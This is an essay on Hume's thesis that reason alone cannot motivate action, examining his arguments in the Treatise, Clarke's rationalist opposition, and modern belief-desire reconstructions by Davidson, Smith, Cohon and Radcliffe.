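# Hume's thesis that reason alone cannot motivate action, and its modern reconstructions

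## Beliefs, desires and the question in dispute

The Humean theory of motivation is the view that action always needs a desire as well as a belief. It is named after David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason can direct action but never start it, because every motive comes from a passion, his word for an emotion, feeling or desire. Modern philosophers restated the claim as a theory about two states of mind, belief and desire. It is probably still the majority view, going by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Jonathan Dancy, T. M. Scanlon and many others have rejected it.

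A woman is looking forward to a free evening, but her aunt is ill on the other side of town. She comes to believe that she ought to visit, so she gives up her evening and goes. Could that belief have motivated her without the help of a desire?

A Humean answers no. If she went, she wanted something, whether for her aunt to have company, to do right by her family, or just to avoid a scolding from her mother. Anti-Humeans, many of whom are also called rationalists, answer that she may have gone without having any such desire beforehand. If asked why she went, she will say that it was the right thing to do, and Russ Shafer-Landau, an anti-Humean, treats answers of this kind as evidence that beliefs can move people. This evidence is weak, because people do not reliably know what causes their own behaviour, and the belief she mentions may still have moved her through a desire she doesn't mention.

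The answer matters outside the theory of action. If moral judgements motivate people by themselves and beliefs cannot, then moral judgements are not beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could be true or false. The answer also affects how to understand patients who can still reason after brain damage but do not act, and what goals an artificial mind could have.

### Belief and desire

A belief represents the world as being a certain way and should change with the evidence. If the niece learns that a friend has moved in with her aunt, she should stop believing that her aunt is alone. But her aunt's being alone is no reason to stop wanting her to have company, and is in fact why the niece wants it. Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit, because beliefs are supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match desires.

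Desire is harder to define, because wanting something shows up in many ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She will tend to make some, enjoy the thought of it, feel the lack of it, and find her mind drifting back to it. According to the most widely held theory, the tendency to act is essential and the rest are side effects. In its usual version, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A cruder version, which leaves out belief and equates desiring something with tending to act so as to bring it about, absurdly implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter.

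Even that account may count too many states as desires. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and whose nerves then make her serve that way, although she does not want to double fault. Some philosophers therefore try to explain the essence of desire in terms of pleasure or attention.

The word "desire" is also ambiguous. The niece might say sincerely that she didn't want to go, meaning that she would have enjoyed staying on the sofa more. But philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* points out, and in that sense a reluctant visitor can still desire to visit. The wide sense makes the Humean thesis easy to defend, perhaps too easy, because if whatever motivated her to go counts as a desire by definition, nobody could have doubted that she had one.

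Desires also differ in how they depend on one another. The niece wants to catch a bus only as a means to something else, so her desire is instrumental. She has an intrinsic desire if she wants something for its own sake, as when she wants her aunt to feel less alone and would want this even if nothing further came of it. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to be well for the child's sake and also so that he can sleep at night. Some desires fit neither description neatly. If the niece wants to visit her aunt because she wants to be kind, the visit is an instance of kindness rather than a means to it, and the encyclopedia's term for her desire to visit is a "realizer desire".

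Desires can also be standing or occurrent. The niece has cared about her aunt for years, including while asleep or busy with other things. Her desire is a standing one while it has no effect on what she thinks, feels or does, and becomes occurrent, or momentary, when it starts to have one. An occurrent desire need not be felt, since a desire can influence someone who is unaware of it. So if the niece searches her feelings at the front door and finds only a sense of duty, she has not ruled out a desire.

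### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

"Why did she go?" can be a question about her motivating reason, which explains why she acted, or about a normative reason, which counts in favour of acting. Confusing the two causes a lot of trouble. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) gives the example of a cat that meows at the door because she is hungry and wants food. This gives her a motivating reason, but Smith says she has no normative reasons because a cat isn't sophisticated enough to act on considerations that justify what it does.

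The reasons that motivate people often differ from the normative reasons for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If the tax would reduce child obesity, she has a good normative reason to introduce it, but that reason does not motivate her. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, and nothing justifies the murder, so he has a motivating reason but no normative one.

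The dispute over the Humean theory is about motivating reasons, not about whether the niece ought to have gone. A Humean can agree that she ought to have gone regardless of what she wanted.

Philosophers disagree about what a motivating reason is. Smith takes it to be a state of mind, made up of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Dancy takes it to be the consideration in light of which the person acted. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes what motivates an action from what explains it. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivated Othello, and the fact that he believed in it explains the killing. On Dancy's view, the niece's reason would be that her aunt was ill and alone. Choosing between these ways of talking does not settle the Humean question, because even if her reason was a fact about her aunt, we can still ask what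 state of mind she had to be in for that fact to get her onto a bus.

### Davidson's account of a reason

Most modern versions of the Humean theory build on Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Davidson argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair her primary reason. Pro attitudes include wants, urges, moral views and economic prejudices, and they can be as lasting as a lifelong love of children or as brief as a sudden whim to touch someone's elbow. The niece's primary reason might be a pro attitude towards comforting sick relatives, together with the belief that spending the evening at her aunt's would comfort one.

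A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler, all in a single action. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not explain alerting the prowler as something he did for a reason. Likewise, if the niece's knock wakes the neighbour's baby, her concern for her aunt is her reason for knocking but not a reason for which she woke the baby.

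An attitude and a belief can fit an action without being the reason the agent acted. Suppose the niece also hopes to inherit her aunt's house and thinks that visits will help. She now has two primary reasons that fit the visit, but she may have gone purely out of concern. Davidson held that concern is then the reason she went because it caused her to go.

The contentious part of Davidson's view in 1963 was that reasons cause actions. A. I. Melden and other philosophers influenced by the later Wittgenstein held that giving a reason redescribes an action and does not name its cause. When we learn that a driver raised his arm in order to signal, we learn that the arm-raising was a signal. Davidson replied that people often redescribe events by their causes, as when they call an injury a burn. Others objected that causes fall under laws, and that no law predicts what a person with a given reason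 will do. Davidson pointed out that nobody has a law that predicts which blows will break which windows either, yet a person who sees a rock go through a window knows what broke it. These replies seem good enough to keep causal explanation viable, though Davidson did not claim that causation by a matching belief and desire was a complete account of acting for a reason.

The account also explains why the niece never mentions a desire. It is usually pointless to state both halves of a primary reason. A sailor who says that she is easing the jib to stop the mainsail from backing doesn't need to add that she wants to stop it. Similarly, the niece's "I thought I ought to" could state her belief and omit a desire that is too obvious to mention.

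Davidson insisted that a pro attitude is different from a conviction that something is worth doing. His example was a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea. This shows that someone can want to do something without approving of it, but it doesn't help with the niece, who, as the anti-Humean describes her, approves of an action without any prior desire to do it. Pamela Hieronymi complains in *Reasons for Action* (2011) that Davidson's answer has made it difficult to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of an action. The worry is understandable, because the niece was thinking about her aunt, while the primary reason is a pair of facts about the niece.

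### Four claims under Hume's name

People who call themselves Humeans about motivation do not all believe the same thing. At least four claims pass under Hume's name:

1. Action needs a desire.
2. Belief alone never suffices for action. With no desire present, a belief moves nobody.
3. Beliefs and desires are separable. For any belief and any desire, a mind could have either without the other.
4. Reasoning cannot produce a new intrinsic desire unless it starts from a desire.

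(1) and (2) are different claims. Some philosophers think that there are besires, single states that represent the world as a belief does and motivate as a desire does. If the niece's conviction that she ought to go is a besire, then she had a desire, as (1) requires, but her belief was enough to move her. Separability rules out besires, since a belief that is also a desire cannot exist without that desire. Conversely, some philosophers hold that intentions are motivating states in their own right and do not reduce to desires. If the niece could go simply because she decided to, without any desire, then (1) would be false even if no belief ever moved anyone by itself.

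The usual case for separability is that people with the same beliefs act differently. Suppose the niece has a sister who shares all her beliefs, including that one ought to visit sick aunts, but who stays at home. A natural explanation is that the sisters want different things. Shafer-Landau replies that they may differ in some belief nobody has noticed, or that the sister's belief may have motivated her a little but been outweighed by the appeal of television. The example therefore makes separability plausible but doesn't prove it.

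Claim (4) is about where intrinsic desires come from. It is limited to intrinsic desires because hardly anyone doubts that reasoning produces instrumental ones. For example, the niece wants to reach her aunt, works out that the bus goes there, and so wants to catch the bus. The claim also concerns only reasoning. A Humean can allow that people come to want the Columbus Blue Jackets to win at ice hockey because of their friends or home town, as long as they did not reason their way to that desire from beliefs alone.

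In another version of the evening, (1) is true and (4) is false. The niece is on the sofa with no wish to go anywhere. She reflects that her aunt is ill, that illness is lonely, and that she is the only relative nearby, and she concludes that she ought to visit. That conclusion produces a new desire to keep her aunt company for its own sake. The desire combines with her belief about the bus, and she goes. Because she acts on a desire, and her moral belief does not move her without one, the case is consistent with both (1) and (2). It is also consistent with separability, because a belief can cause a desire and still be separate from it, as a match is separate from the fire it starts. Only (4) fails, since her reasoning began with beliefs and ended in an intrinsic desire. Nagel calls a desire that a person has because of reasoning or deliberation a motivated desire.

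Smith, for example, accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects Hume's own account of how reason bears on desire. If the niece believes that she would want to visit if her desires were fully coherent, then wanting to visit fits that belief better than indifference does. A rational person tends to move towards the better fit. According to Smith, this tendency towards coherence produces the new desire without the help of a further desire to be coherent.

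Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, thinks that this concedes the main point. If reasoning can create desires out of beliefs, it can raise "an army of new desires" against the old ones, which fits oddly with Hume's description of reason as the slave of the passions. Sinhababu therefore builds into the theory a condition like (4) but stricter, that reasoning without a desire among its premises cannot create a desire, remove one or change its strength. Philip Pettit had already objected, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's defence of the Humean theory did not bring out the central issue between the two sides. Smith replies that what motivating states consist of and whether beliefs can rationally produce desires are separate issues, and that his argument was about the first.

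He is entitled to the distinction, but the other issue decides how much reason can do. A Humean who holds on to (4) has to say that the niece on the sofa already wanted something relevant, most likely to do whatever she ought to do. On this view, her reasoning showed her a way to satisfy that desire, and her wish to visit is a realizer desire, not a new intrinsic one. The rationalist can agree that she wants to go by the time she puts on her coat, but says that she need not have had any such desire beforehand.

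## Hume's arguments that reason alone cannot move or restrain us

Most moral philosophers before Hume held that people act well when their reason defeats their passions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives the example of Plato's *Republic*, in which the rational part of a well-ordered soul rules over its appetites. Hume rejected this view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*. He set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an action, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

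Samuel Clarke was the leading rationalist of the day, and his *Discourse* of 1706 grew out of public lectures on natural religion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*. Clarke first argues, in the Christian Classics Ethereal Library's *Proposition I*, that actions can fit or fail to fit a situation, and that anyone who can reason can see this as plainly as a truth of geometry. For example, if an innocent man's life is in my power, it is fitter that I save him than let him die, even if I never promised him anything.

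Clarke thought that seeing what is fit also moves people to do it. He held that the will follows "the reason of the thing" as naturally as the understanding accepts a proof, and that someone who knowingly acts unjustly is as absurd as someone who insists that a whole is not equal to all its parts. He admitted, though, that people cannot help accepting a plain truth but are free not to act on it. When they fail to act on it, he blamed either careless thinking or a corrupting passion. God suffers from neither, and so always acts on the reason of things. On this view, the niece needs no desire to move her to visit her aunt. She sees that a visit is the fitting response to a sick and lonely relative, and if she stays on the sofa, her love of comfort has got in the way.

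### The argument from two kinds of reasoning

Hume's first argument divides reasoning into two kinds and denies that either moves anyone:

1. All reasoning is either demonstration, which compares ideas as mathematics does, or probable reasoning, which uses experience to find causes and effects.
2. Demonstration alone never causes an action.
3. Probable reasoning alone never causes an action.
4. Therefore, reason alone never causes an action.

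To support the claim about demonstration, Hume described a merchant who adds up his accounts with a customer. The merchant wants to know what sum will pay his debt, or will buy as much at market as all the separate items together. Arithmetic helps him do something he already wanted to do, and the total would not motivate him if he had no interest in debts or markets.

Discovering causes is more obviously practical, but Hume thought that it too only serves existing concerns. People are drawn to what they expect to bring pleasure and averse to what they expect to bring pain, and these feelings spread to the causes and effects of those things. A man with toothache who learns that clove oil numbs pain will start to want clove oil. The discovery directs his aversion to pain but does not create it. If he were indifferent to both clove oil and numbness, the connection between them would not concern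 him.

The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes that reason only discovers facts, whether about ideas or about the world. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls this a terrible premise for the purpose, because anyone who needs persuading of the conclusion will think there is also a third kind of reasoning, about what to do.

Clarke could even have accepted the division and attacked the next premise. He thought that fitness moves people and that it is something like a geometrical relation, so reasoning about it would count as demonstration. Hume wrote that hardly anyone would assert that demonstration alone ever causes an action, but Clarke came very close to asserting this. Hume's example of the merchant's sums doesn't answer Clarke, who never held that arithmetic motivates people.

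Hume had a better reply in Book 3 of the *Treatise*, where he wrote in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it. A rationalist who thinks that eternal relations bind every rational mind has to show that perceiving them must move every such mind. But we can learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody could know this just by thinking about the relations. This is a good objection to Clarke, who offers little evidence for the link beyond his comparison with mathematics.

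If only experience can tell us what causes what, Hume cannot prove by reflection that reasoning will *never* move anyone. Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, quotes Hume's principle that "any thing may produce any thing", which leaves no obvious way to rule reason out as a cause in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes the argument from two kinds of reasoning as largely empirical. If so, it can show at most that people have not acted from reasoning alone, and Hume's example of a merchant and his remarks about pleasure and pain are weak evidence even for that.

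Hume is right that causal knowledge doesn't move people while they care about neither the cause nor the effect. But this doesn't refute the rationalist, who claims that the niece can start out indifferent and come to care because of what she works out. Hume would need a separate reason to deny this, and it is not clear that he wanted to deny it in every case, since he says that the *prospect* of pleasure arouses desire.

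### The argument from contrary impulses

A rationalist could concede that reason never starts an action and still hold that it can stop one. On this fallback view passions are the engine and reason is the brake. Hume's second argument is meant to rule it out:

1. Only a contrary impulse can stop or slow the impulse of a passion.
2. Whatever can supply a contrary impulse could also produce an act of will if nothing opposed it.
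3. Reason alone cannot produce an act of will.
4. Therefore, reason alone cannot stop or slow the impulse of a passion.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who values her health and knows that another slice of cake would be bad for it, but eats the slice anyway. According to Hume, her craving defeated her desire to be healthy. Her knowledge about the cake had no force of its own, so he thinks people are wrong to describe such cases as passion defeating reason.

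The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this argument as a corollary of the argument from two kinds of reasoning, because it uses that argument's conclusion as a premise. It therefore gives no independent support to the claim that reason cannot move us. It adds the principle that anything able to hold back a passion must also be able to act as a motive, which rules out the fallback view that reason can restrain us even though it cannot move us.

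That principle is doubtful. Hume thought of passions as forces, but even in mechanics something can slow an object without being able to set it moving, as friction does with a rolling ball. The same may be true of the mind. Counting to ten can cool a temper without supplying any opposing desire, whereas Hume denied that reason could keep the mind in suspense for even a moment. He could fairly reply that a person who starts counting presumably wants to keep her temper, but that explains why she started and doesn't rescue the principle.

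Hume's own examples include another exception. He says that if you convince him that a fruit is not as delicious as he thought, his longing for it ceases. The longing ends because the belief behind it has gone, not because a contrary impulse opposed it, and he will no longer reach for the fruit. Hume says that in such cases the passion yields to reason "without any opposition", so he does not count them as reason opposing passion. That is consistent, but it means that reasoning can prevent an action, so he can conclude only that reasoning cannot prevent an action while the passion behind it remains.

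### The representation argument

The third argument does not mention impulses. In Hume's theory of mind, ideas are copies. Someone's idea of a lemon copies the colour and taste that she once experienced, and it can be a good or a bad copy. A belief is an especially lively idea. But a passion is what he called an "original existence", an experience in its own right that copies nothing. A man who is angry is simply in a certain condition, as he is when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Lee, in *The "original existence" argument*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

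1. Something is contrary to reason only if it is a representation that fails to match what it represents.
2. A passion is an original existence, and so is not a copy.
3. Whatever is not a copy is not a representation.
4. Therefore, no passion is contrary to reason.

The comparison with height has embarrassed even Hume's admirers. Anger is directed at someone and is about something, whereas being five feet tall is not. Qu collects some of the reactions in *The Simple Duality*, including Annette Baier's "one very silly paragraph" and Robert Fogelin's "disaster". Hume also seems to contradict himself. Galvagni (2021) points out in *Where is the Fury?* that earlier in Book 2 Hume defines anger as a desire for the misery of a hated person. Anger in this sense has a cause, such as an injury, a person as its object, and that person's suffering as its end.

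So anger does refer to something. Galvagni suggests that Hume had two ways of describing a passion, by its structure and by what it is like to feel, and that he meant only the feeling when he compared anger to thirst. Qu's solution is more helpful because it bears on what the argument needs. Qu distinguishes being directed at a thing from representing it. To represent something, in Hume's sense, a mental state must resemble it and derive from it. Anger at John is directed at John without resembling him, much as an arrow on a signpost can point to a village without looking like one. The argument needs only the claim that passions are not copies, so it does not depend on Hume's comparison of being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall.

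Even the claim that passions are not copies is hard to reconcile with Hume's account of sympathy in the *Treatise*. He explains sympathy as a process in which one person's idea of another's feeling becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. If I catch your grief, mine resembles yours and derives from it, which sounds a lot like copying. Cottrell, in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*, argues that this part of Book 2 conflicts with the popular reading that Hume explains representation largely by copying. Perhaps Hume had some other account of representation in mind, but we can't tell whether passions lack representation in that sense until someone says what the account was.

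The larger weakness is the premise that only a false representation can be contrary to reason. A man might know that his neighbour has done him a kindness, misunderstand nothing about it, and still be furious with him for it. A rationalist will say that his anger is unreasonable. Hume's premise rules out that verdict from the start, because the man has no false beliefs. Millgram asks why anyone who takes practical reasoning seriously should agree that reason is only the discovery of truth and falsehood. He also asks why a state of mind could not both represent the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do.

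According to Millgram, Hume found his premises so natural because he thought of the contents of the mind as something like pictures. The same picture of a golden mountain can be a belief or a daydream, and writing "belief" across the top wouldn't distinguish them, because the word would just become part of the picture. Hume distinguished them by vivacity, or roughly how bright the picture is, with beliefs brighter than daydreams. But desire has no place on this scale, because more evidence makes a belief more vivid without turning it into a desire, and a desire that fades does not become a belief. Since brightness was Hume's only way to distinguish kinds of picture, he had to treat desires as something other than pictures.

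If this is right, modern Humeans cannot simply take over the representation argument. They think that a desire has a content, for example that the aunt should have company, and few of them think that mental contents are pictures. Hume later gave up the view that ideas of the same thing can differ only in brightness, and Millgram notes that Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* contains no successor to the arguments that depended on that view. This is circumstantial evidence for this reading.

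### What the argument does in Book 3

Hume repeated the representation argument in Book 3 and extended it from passions to acts of will and actions, which he called "original facts and realities". There he began by defining reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, and truth as agreement either with the relations between ideas or with matters of fact. He argued that passions, acts of will and actions cannot agree or disagree with anything in this way, so they cannot be true or false, and cannot conform to reason or conflict with it.

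Hume concluded directly from this that deserving praise is not the same as being reasonable, since actions can deserve praise or blame but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. He also considered whether an action might be false indirectly, through the beliefs it causes in other people. For example, someone who sees him through a window behaving lewdly with his neighbour's wife may suppose that she is his own wife. Hume replied that he would not be doing it to mislead anyone, and that it would be odd to trace all immorality to the onlooker's mistake.

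Hume concluded that reason cannot directly cause an action by approving of it, or prevent one by contradicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by contrasting passions with opinions. We adopt an opinion when reasoning supports it and drop it when reasoning refutes it, but nobody can refute a passion, so reasoning cannot get rid of one in that way. Hume then combined his conclusion with the premise that morals influence action to argue that moral distinctions do not come from reason.

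But the representation argument leaves open the possibility that reaching a conclusion could cause or end a passion without approving or contradicting it, as an alarm clock ends sleep without contradicting it. The argument therefore concerns whether reason can *assess* passions. A Humean who wants to show that reasoning cannot *cause* them has to go back to the argument from two kinds of reasoning.

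### Unreasonable passions and the scratched finger

Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in only two senses, both of them loose. It can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man hears his cat at night and is terrified of a burglar. Or a person can act on it by means that won't achieve its end, as when the same man hangs up a lucky horseshoe to keep burglars out. In Book 3 Hume combined both mistakes in one example, in which a person sees a fruit at a distance, wrongly thinks it will taste good, and then chooses a way of reaching it that won't work. Strictly speaking, even these are faults in the person's judgements, and neither the desire for the fruit nor the attempt to reach it is unreasonable.

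As evidence, Hume claimed that our passions give way the moment we discover the error. A desire for a fruit often does end when we learn that it tastes bad, but plenty of people know that the spider in the bath is harmless and still fear it. Since they have no false belief about the spider, their fear is not unreasonable in either of Hume's senses, although most people would consider a phobia a typical irrational fear. Hume could call the fear unpleasant and inconvenient, but he has ruled out the sense of "irrational" that would apply to it.

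The most famous passage in the section follows from the same restriction. Hume thought reason can neither justify nor condemn a passion unless a false belief or a mistaken choice of means is involved. For example, he held that it is not contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater.

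As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, Hume thought there are grounds for condemning a man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, but that they lie in how human beings feel about suffering and not in reason alone. A being who felt nothing about the welfare of others could know every fact about the end of the world and have no preference against it.

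Hume's example of the man who ruins himself for a stranger is not selfish, so the passage does not defend selfishness. The person who prefers her lesser good is the most familiar of the three examples, since most people have stayed up too late knowing that they would regret it. Many philosophers who would hesitate to say that reason requires kindness readily say that it requires prudence, but Hume denied both. He compared the pull of a trivial pleasure to a one-pound weight that lifts a hundred pounds because of its position on the lever.

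The three examples are consequences of Hume's claim that only false beliefs are contrary to reason, not arguments for it. A reader who finds it obvious that the man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched is irrational therefore has a reason to reject the claim. A Humean can reply that the reader is reacting to how horrifying the man is, and that calling him irrational adds only emphasis. The example alone cannot settle this disagreement.

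### Calm passions

Hume also had to explain why nearly everyone believes that reason and passion conflict. He argued that people mistake one kind of passion for reason. Reasoning usually goes on without any noticeable emotion. Some desires are just as calm, and Hume said that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. People who judge by the feeling conclude that a calm desire must be a product of reason.

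Hume listed two kinds of calm desire. The first consists of instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. The second is a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, considered simply as good and evil. The same passion can be calm or violent. Resentment may be a settled attitude, but a man who has just been injured can feel it so strongly that he wants the offender to suffer even if he gains nothing by it himself.

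A calm passion can be strong. Hume observed that people often knowingly act against their own interest and often resist a violent passion in pursuit of their plans, so neither the thought of their greatest good nor the most intense feeling of the moment always governs them. Which passion prevails depends on the person's character and present mood. Hume called the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind", and added that nobody has it all the time.

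Hume can use this account to explain why the niece found only a sense of duty when she searched her feelings at the front door. Her benevolence towards her aunt may be so calm that it doesn't feel like a desire. Sandis reports that Hume, in his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, allowed a popular sense of "reason" in which the word means a calm passion of this sort. In that sense reason does move people and oppose their passions, and Clarke's followers were wrong only in taking the calm passion they described for reason in the strict sense.

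This shows that a motive that feels like reason could be a passion, but not that it is one. If reasoning and calm desire feel the same, the niece's feelings are no more evidence for Hume than for Clarke, so Hume needs other evidence to show that calm passions are more than a convenient device.

### What it means for reason to be a slave

The best-known sentence in the *Treatise*, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", comes between the argument from contrary impulses and the representation argument. As *Hume's Ethics* (2023) notes, Hume was no irrationalist, although readers commonly take the sentence to mean that reason is completely powerless. He thought that reasoning greatly affects what people do, as in the case of the man who learned about clove oil. The question is whether reason can also *require* anything of them.

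On the instrumentalist reading of Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions, reason cannot tell people what to want, but it requires them to take the means to whatever they want. Those who don't are irrational. Millgram objects that a slave who gave its master orders would be a very odd one. He thinks Hume's claim means only that no reasoning ends in a desire, an intention or an action, which is all that the surrounding arguments prove, if they prove anything. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, wants nothing else more, and still has no inclination to fetch it. On Millgram's sceptical reading, this person is peculiar but has made no mistake.

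Defenders of the instrumentalist reading point to the word "alone" and suggest that Hume may have meant that reason can reach practical conclusions as long as a desire is among the premises. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so this would reveal nothing special about action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume never says whether it is contrary to reason to ignore the known means to one's end, and interpreters remain divided. The sceptical reading fits the *Treatise* better, since the representation argument implies that no passion or action can conflict with reason, and this includes failing to take the means to one's end.

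The words "ought only to be" still need explaining. If reason can only be a slave, it seems pointless to add that it ought to be one. The phrase is hard to read as advice that life goes better when people don't try to live by reason, because Hume gives no such advice elsewhere in the section, and nobody could disobey it if he did. At least on the sceptical reading, the "ought" can't express a requirement of reason either, because there are no such requirements on action.

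With "ought", Hume was more probably rejecting an authority that earlier philosophers had claimed for reason. Clarke had written that the reason of things ought to determine the will of every rational creature. If reason cannot do this, it makes no sense to say that it should, and the only job it ought to have is the one it can do. The rest of Hume's sentence supports this interpretation, since he adds that reason "can never pretend to any other office", and "pretend to" then meant "lay claim to".

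## Whether Hume thought that beliefs can produce desires

Hume called reason "perfectly inert", yet he also explained many of our desires as effects of belief. If a man learns that a fruit is delicious and then wants one, his new belief seems to have produced the desire. Hume scholars disagree about whether he could accept that beliefs produce desires in this way, and so about whether he held what is now called the Humean theory of motivation.

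### The passages on future pleasure

In *Division of the subject*, early in the *Treatise*, Hume explains where most passions come from. When someone feels a pleasure, her mind keeps a copy of it, called an idea. When the idea returns, it produces a new impression, such as desire or hope.

In *Of the influence of belief*, Hume argues that ideas of pleasure and pain move us only when we believe that the things they represent exist or will exist. He thinks we would be badly off if only present pains and pleasures moved us, because we would foresee disasters and do nothing to avoid them, and also if every idea of them moved us, because we would have no peace from our daydreams. Belief makes an idea almost as lively as a sensation, and so gives it a similar influence on the passions. Hume adds that this helps to explain how "our reasonings from causation are able to operate on the will and passions".

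Hume returns to the subject in the middle of his argument that reason alone cannot move us. He says that the prospect of pain or pleasure from an object makes us feel aversion or propensity towards it, but that this impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". Yet people usually get the prospect of pleasure by reasoning. A shopper looks at a peach, remembers enjoying others like it, and infers that this one would taste good too, which is probable reasoning by Hume's own definition. This reasoning produces a belief, and the belief seems to produce a desire, so it is hard to see in what sense reason is inert.

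The puzzle does not cover every desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hume thought that some instincts, such as hunger and the wish for our friends to do well, produce pleasure and pain rather than arise from them.

### Inert reasoning and active beliefs

Many recent commentators solve the puzzle by denying that "reason" means belief. In *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, Radcliffe lists their proposals but disagrees with them. Rachel Cohon thinks that the process of reasoning does not motivate anyone, but that the beliefs it produces can. David Owen says much the same about the faculty of reason. Kail holds that beliefs about good and evil can motivate because they contain representations of pleasure and pain, while Charles Pigden thinks that only beliefs not reached by inference can motivate.

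On Cohon's reading, Hume still accepts claim (1) of the four attributed to him, that action needs a desire. The man's belief about the fruit produces a desire, and he acts on that desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume seems to think that a state other than a passion could lead to an intentional action only by producing a passion, though he never argues for this. He can also accept separability, because he thought that a cause and its effect are always distinct. But on this reading he rejects the claim of some modern Humeans, such as Sinhababu, that beliefs cannot produce desires.

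Radcliffe objects that Hume says only that reason *alone* cannot move us, and he clearly thinks that reason helps. But a process of reasoning can help only by supplying beliefs. If "reason" excludes beliefs when Hume calls it inert, he is using the word in a different sense when he says that reason assists the passions.

This is a good objection, but not a decisive one. Reason could contribute to motivation through the beliefs it produces, so Hume could say that reason alone cannot motivate action without meaning that beliefs cannot. But if this is all he meant, his thesis is much less interesting than he made it sound.

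The encyclopedia mentions another possible reply, that the belief that a fruit causes pleasure does not come from reason alone because it depends on having felt pleasure. But for Hume every belief about causes depends on past experience, including the belief that rain makes pavements wet. Hardly any belief about the world would then come from reason alone, and Hume's thesis would imply almost nothing about what beliefs can do.

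### Radcliffe's reading and the later works

In *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy* (2012), Radcliffe defends the traditional view that Hume's arguments support the modern Humean theory. She grants that the newer view is consistent with one reading of the *Treatise*, but argues that two later works, the *Dissertation on the Passions* and the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, do not support it. She takes Hume to say in those works that all motivation begins in "taste", which she distinguishes from belief.

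Hume's clearest statement is in "Concerning Moral Sentiment", an appendix to the *Enquiry*, where he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants that because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Hume concludes that reason can never account for our ultimate ends. Reason only shows us how to reach happiness or avoid misery. Taste gives us pleasure or pain, and so it is "the first spring or impulse to desire and volition".

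Radcliffe's account of how motives arise fits this well. Her example is a cool drink on a hot day:

1. I once had such a drink and enjoyed it.
2. Because of that pleasure, I now desire drinks with those features.
3. I infer that some drink I have never tried has the same features.
4. My desire extends to the new drink.

The belief in step 3 gives the desire a new object, but the desire comes from a pleasure I actually felt. On this account, Hume can say that the prospect of pleasure moves us without conceding that a belief does so by itself.

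The later works do not settle the matter, however. A man who can give no reason for hating pain may still have had no desire to avoid it until he believed that some was coming. The *Enquiry* may also only be repeating an old view, since Hume had already called the perception of pain and pleasure the "chief spring" of our actions in the *Treatise*, in the same section where he says that believed ideas influence the passions.

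The *Dissertation* gives some support to both readings. Hume writes there that reason has no influence except so far as it "touches some passion or affection", which fits Radcliffe's reading, since a passion presumably has to exist before anything can touch it. But he adds that matters of fact are no motive where they "neither excite desire nor aversion", and that qualification would be odd if he thought that matters of fact never excite desire.

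### Learning that a fruit is delicious

Suppose a man has never eaten a mango. A friend whose judgement he trusts tells him that mangoes are delicious, rather like peaches but richer, and he comes to want one. Hume's own example describes the reverse: he longs for a fruit until someone convinces him that it is not as good as he thought.

On Cohon's reading, the man now believes that eating a mango would give him pleasure. His idea of that pleasure becomes lively, and the lively idea causes a new desire. On Radcliffe's reading, he has enjoyed peaches and already desires that sort of taste. He learns from his friend's remark that he can also find it in mangoes.

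Cohon's and Radcliffe's readings both require that the person has felt pleasure before. Hume holds that ideas are copies of impressions, so someone who had never felt pleasure would have no idea of it and could not believe that any was coming. Cohon's reading requires only that the past pleasure left an idea, while Radcliffe's requires that it also left a desire.

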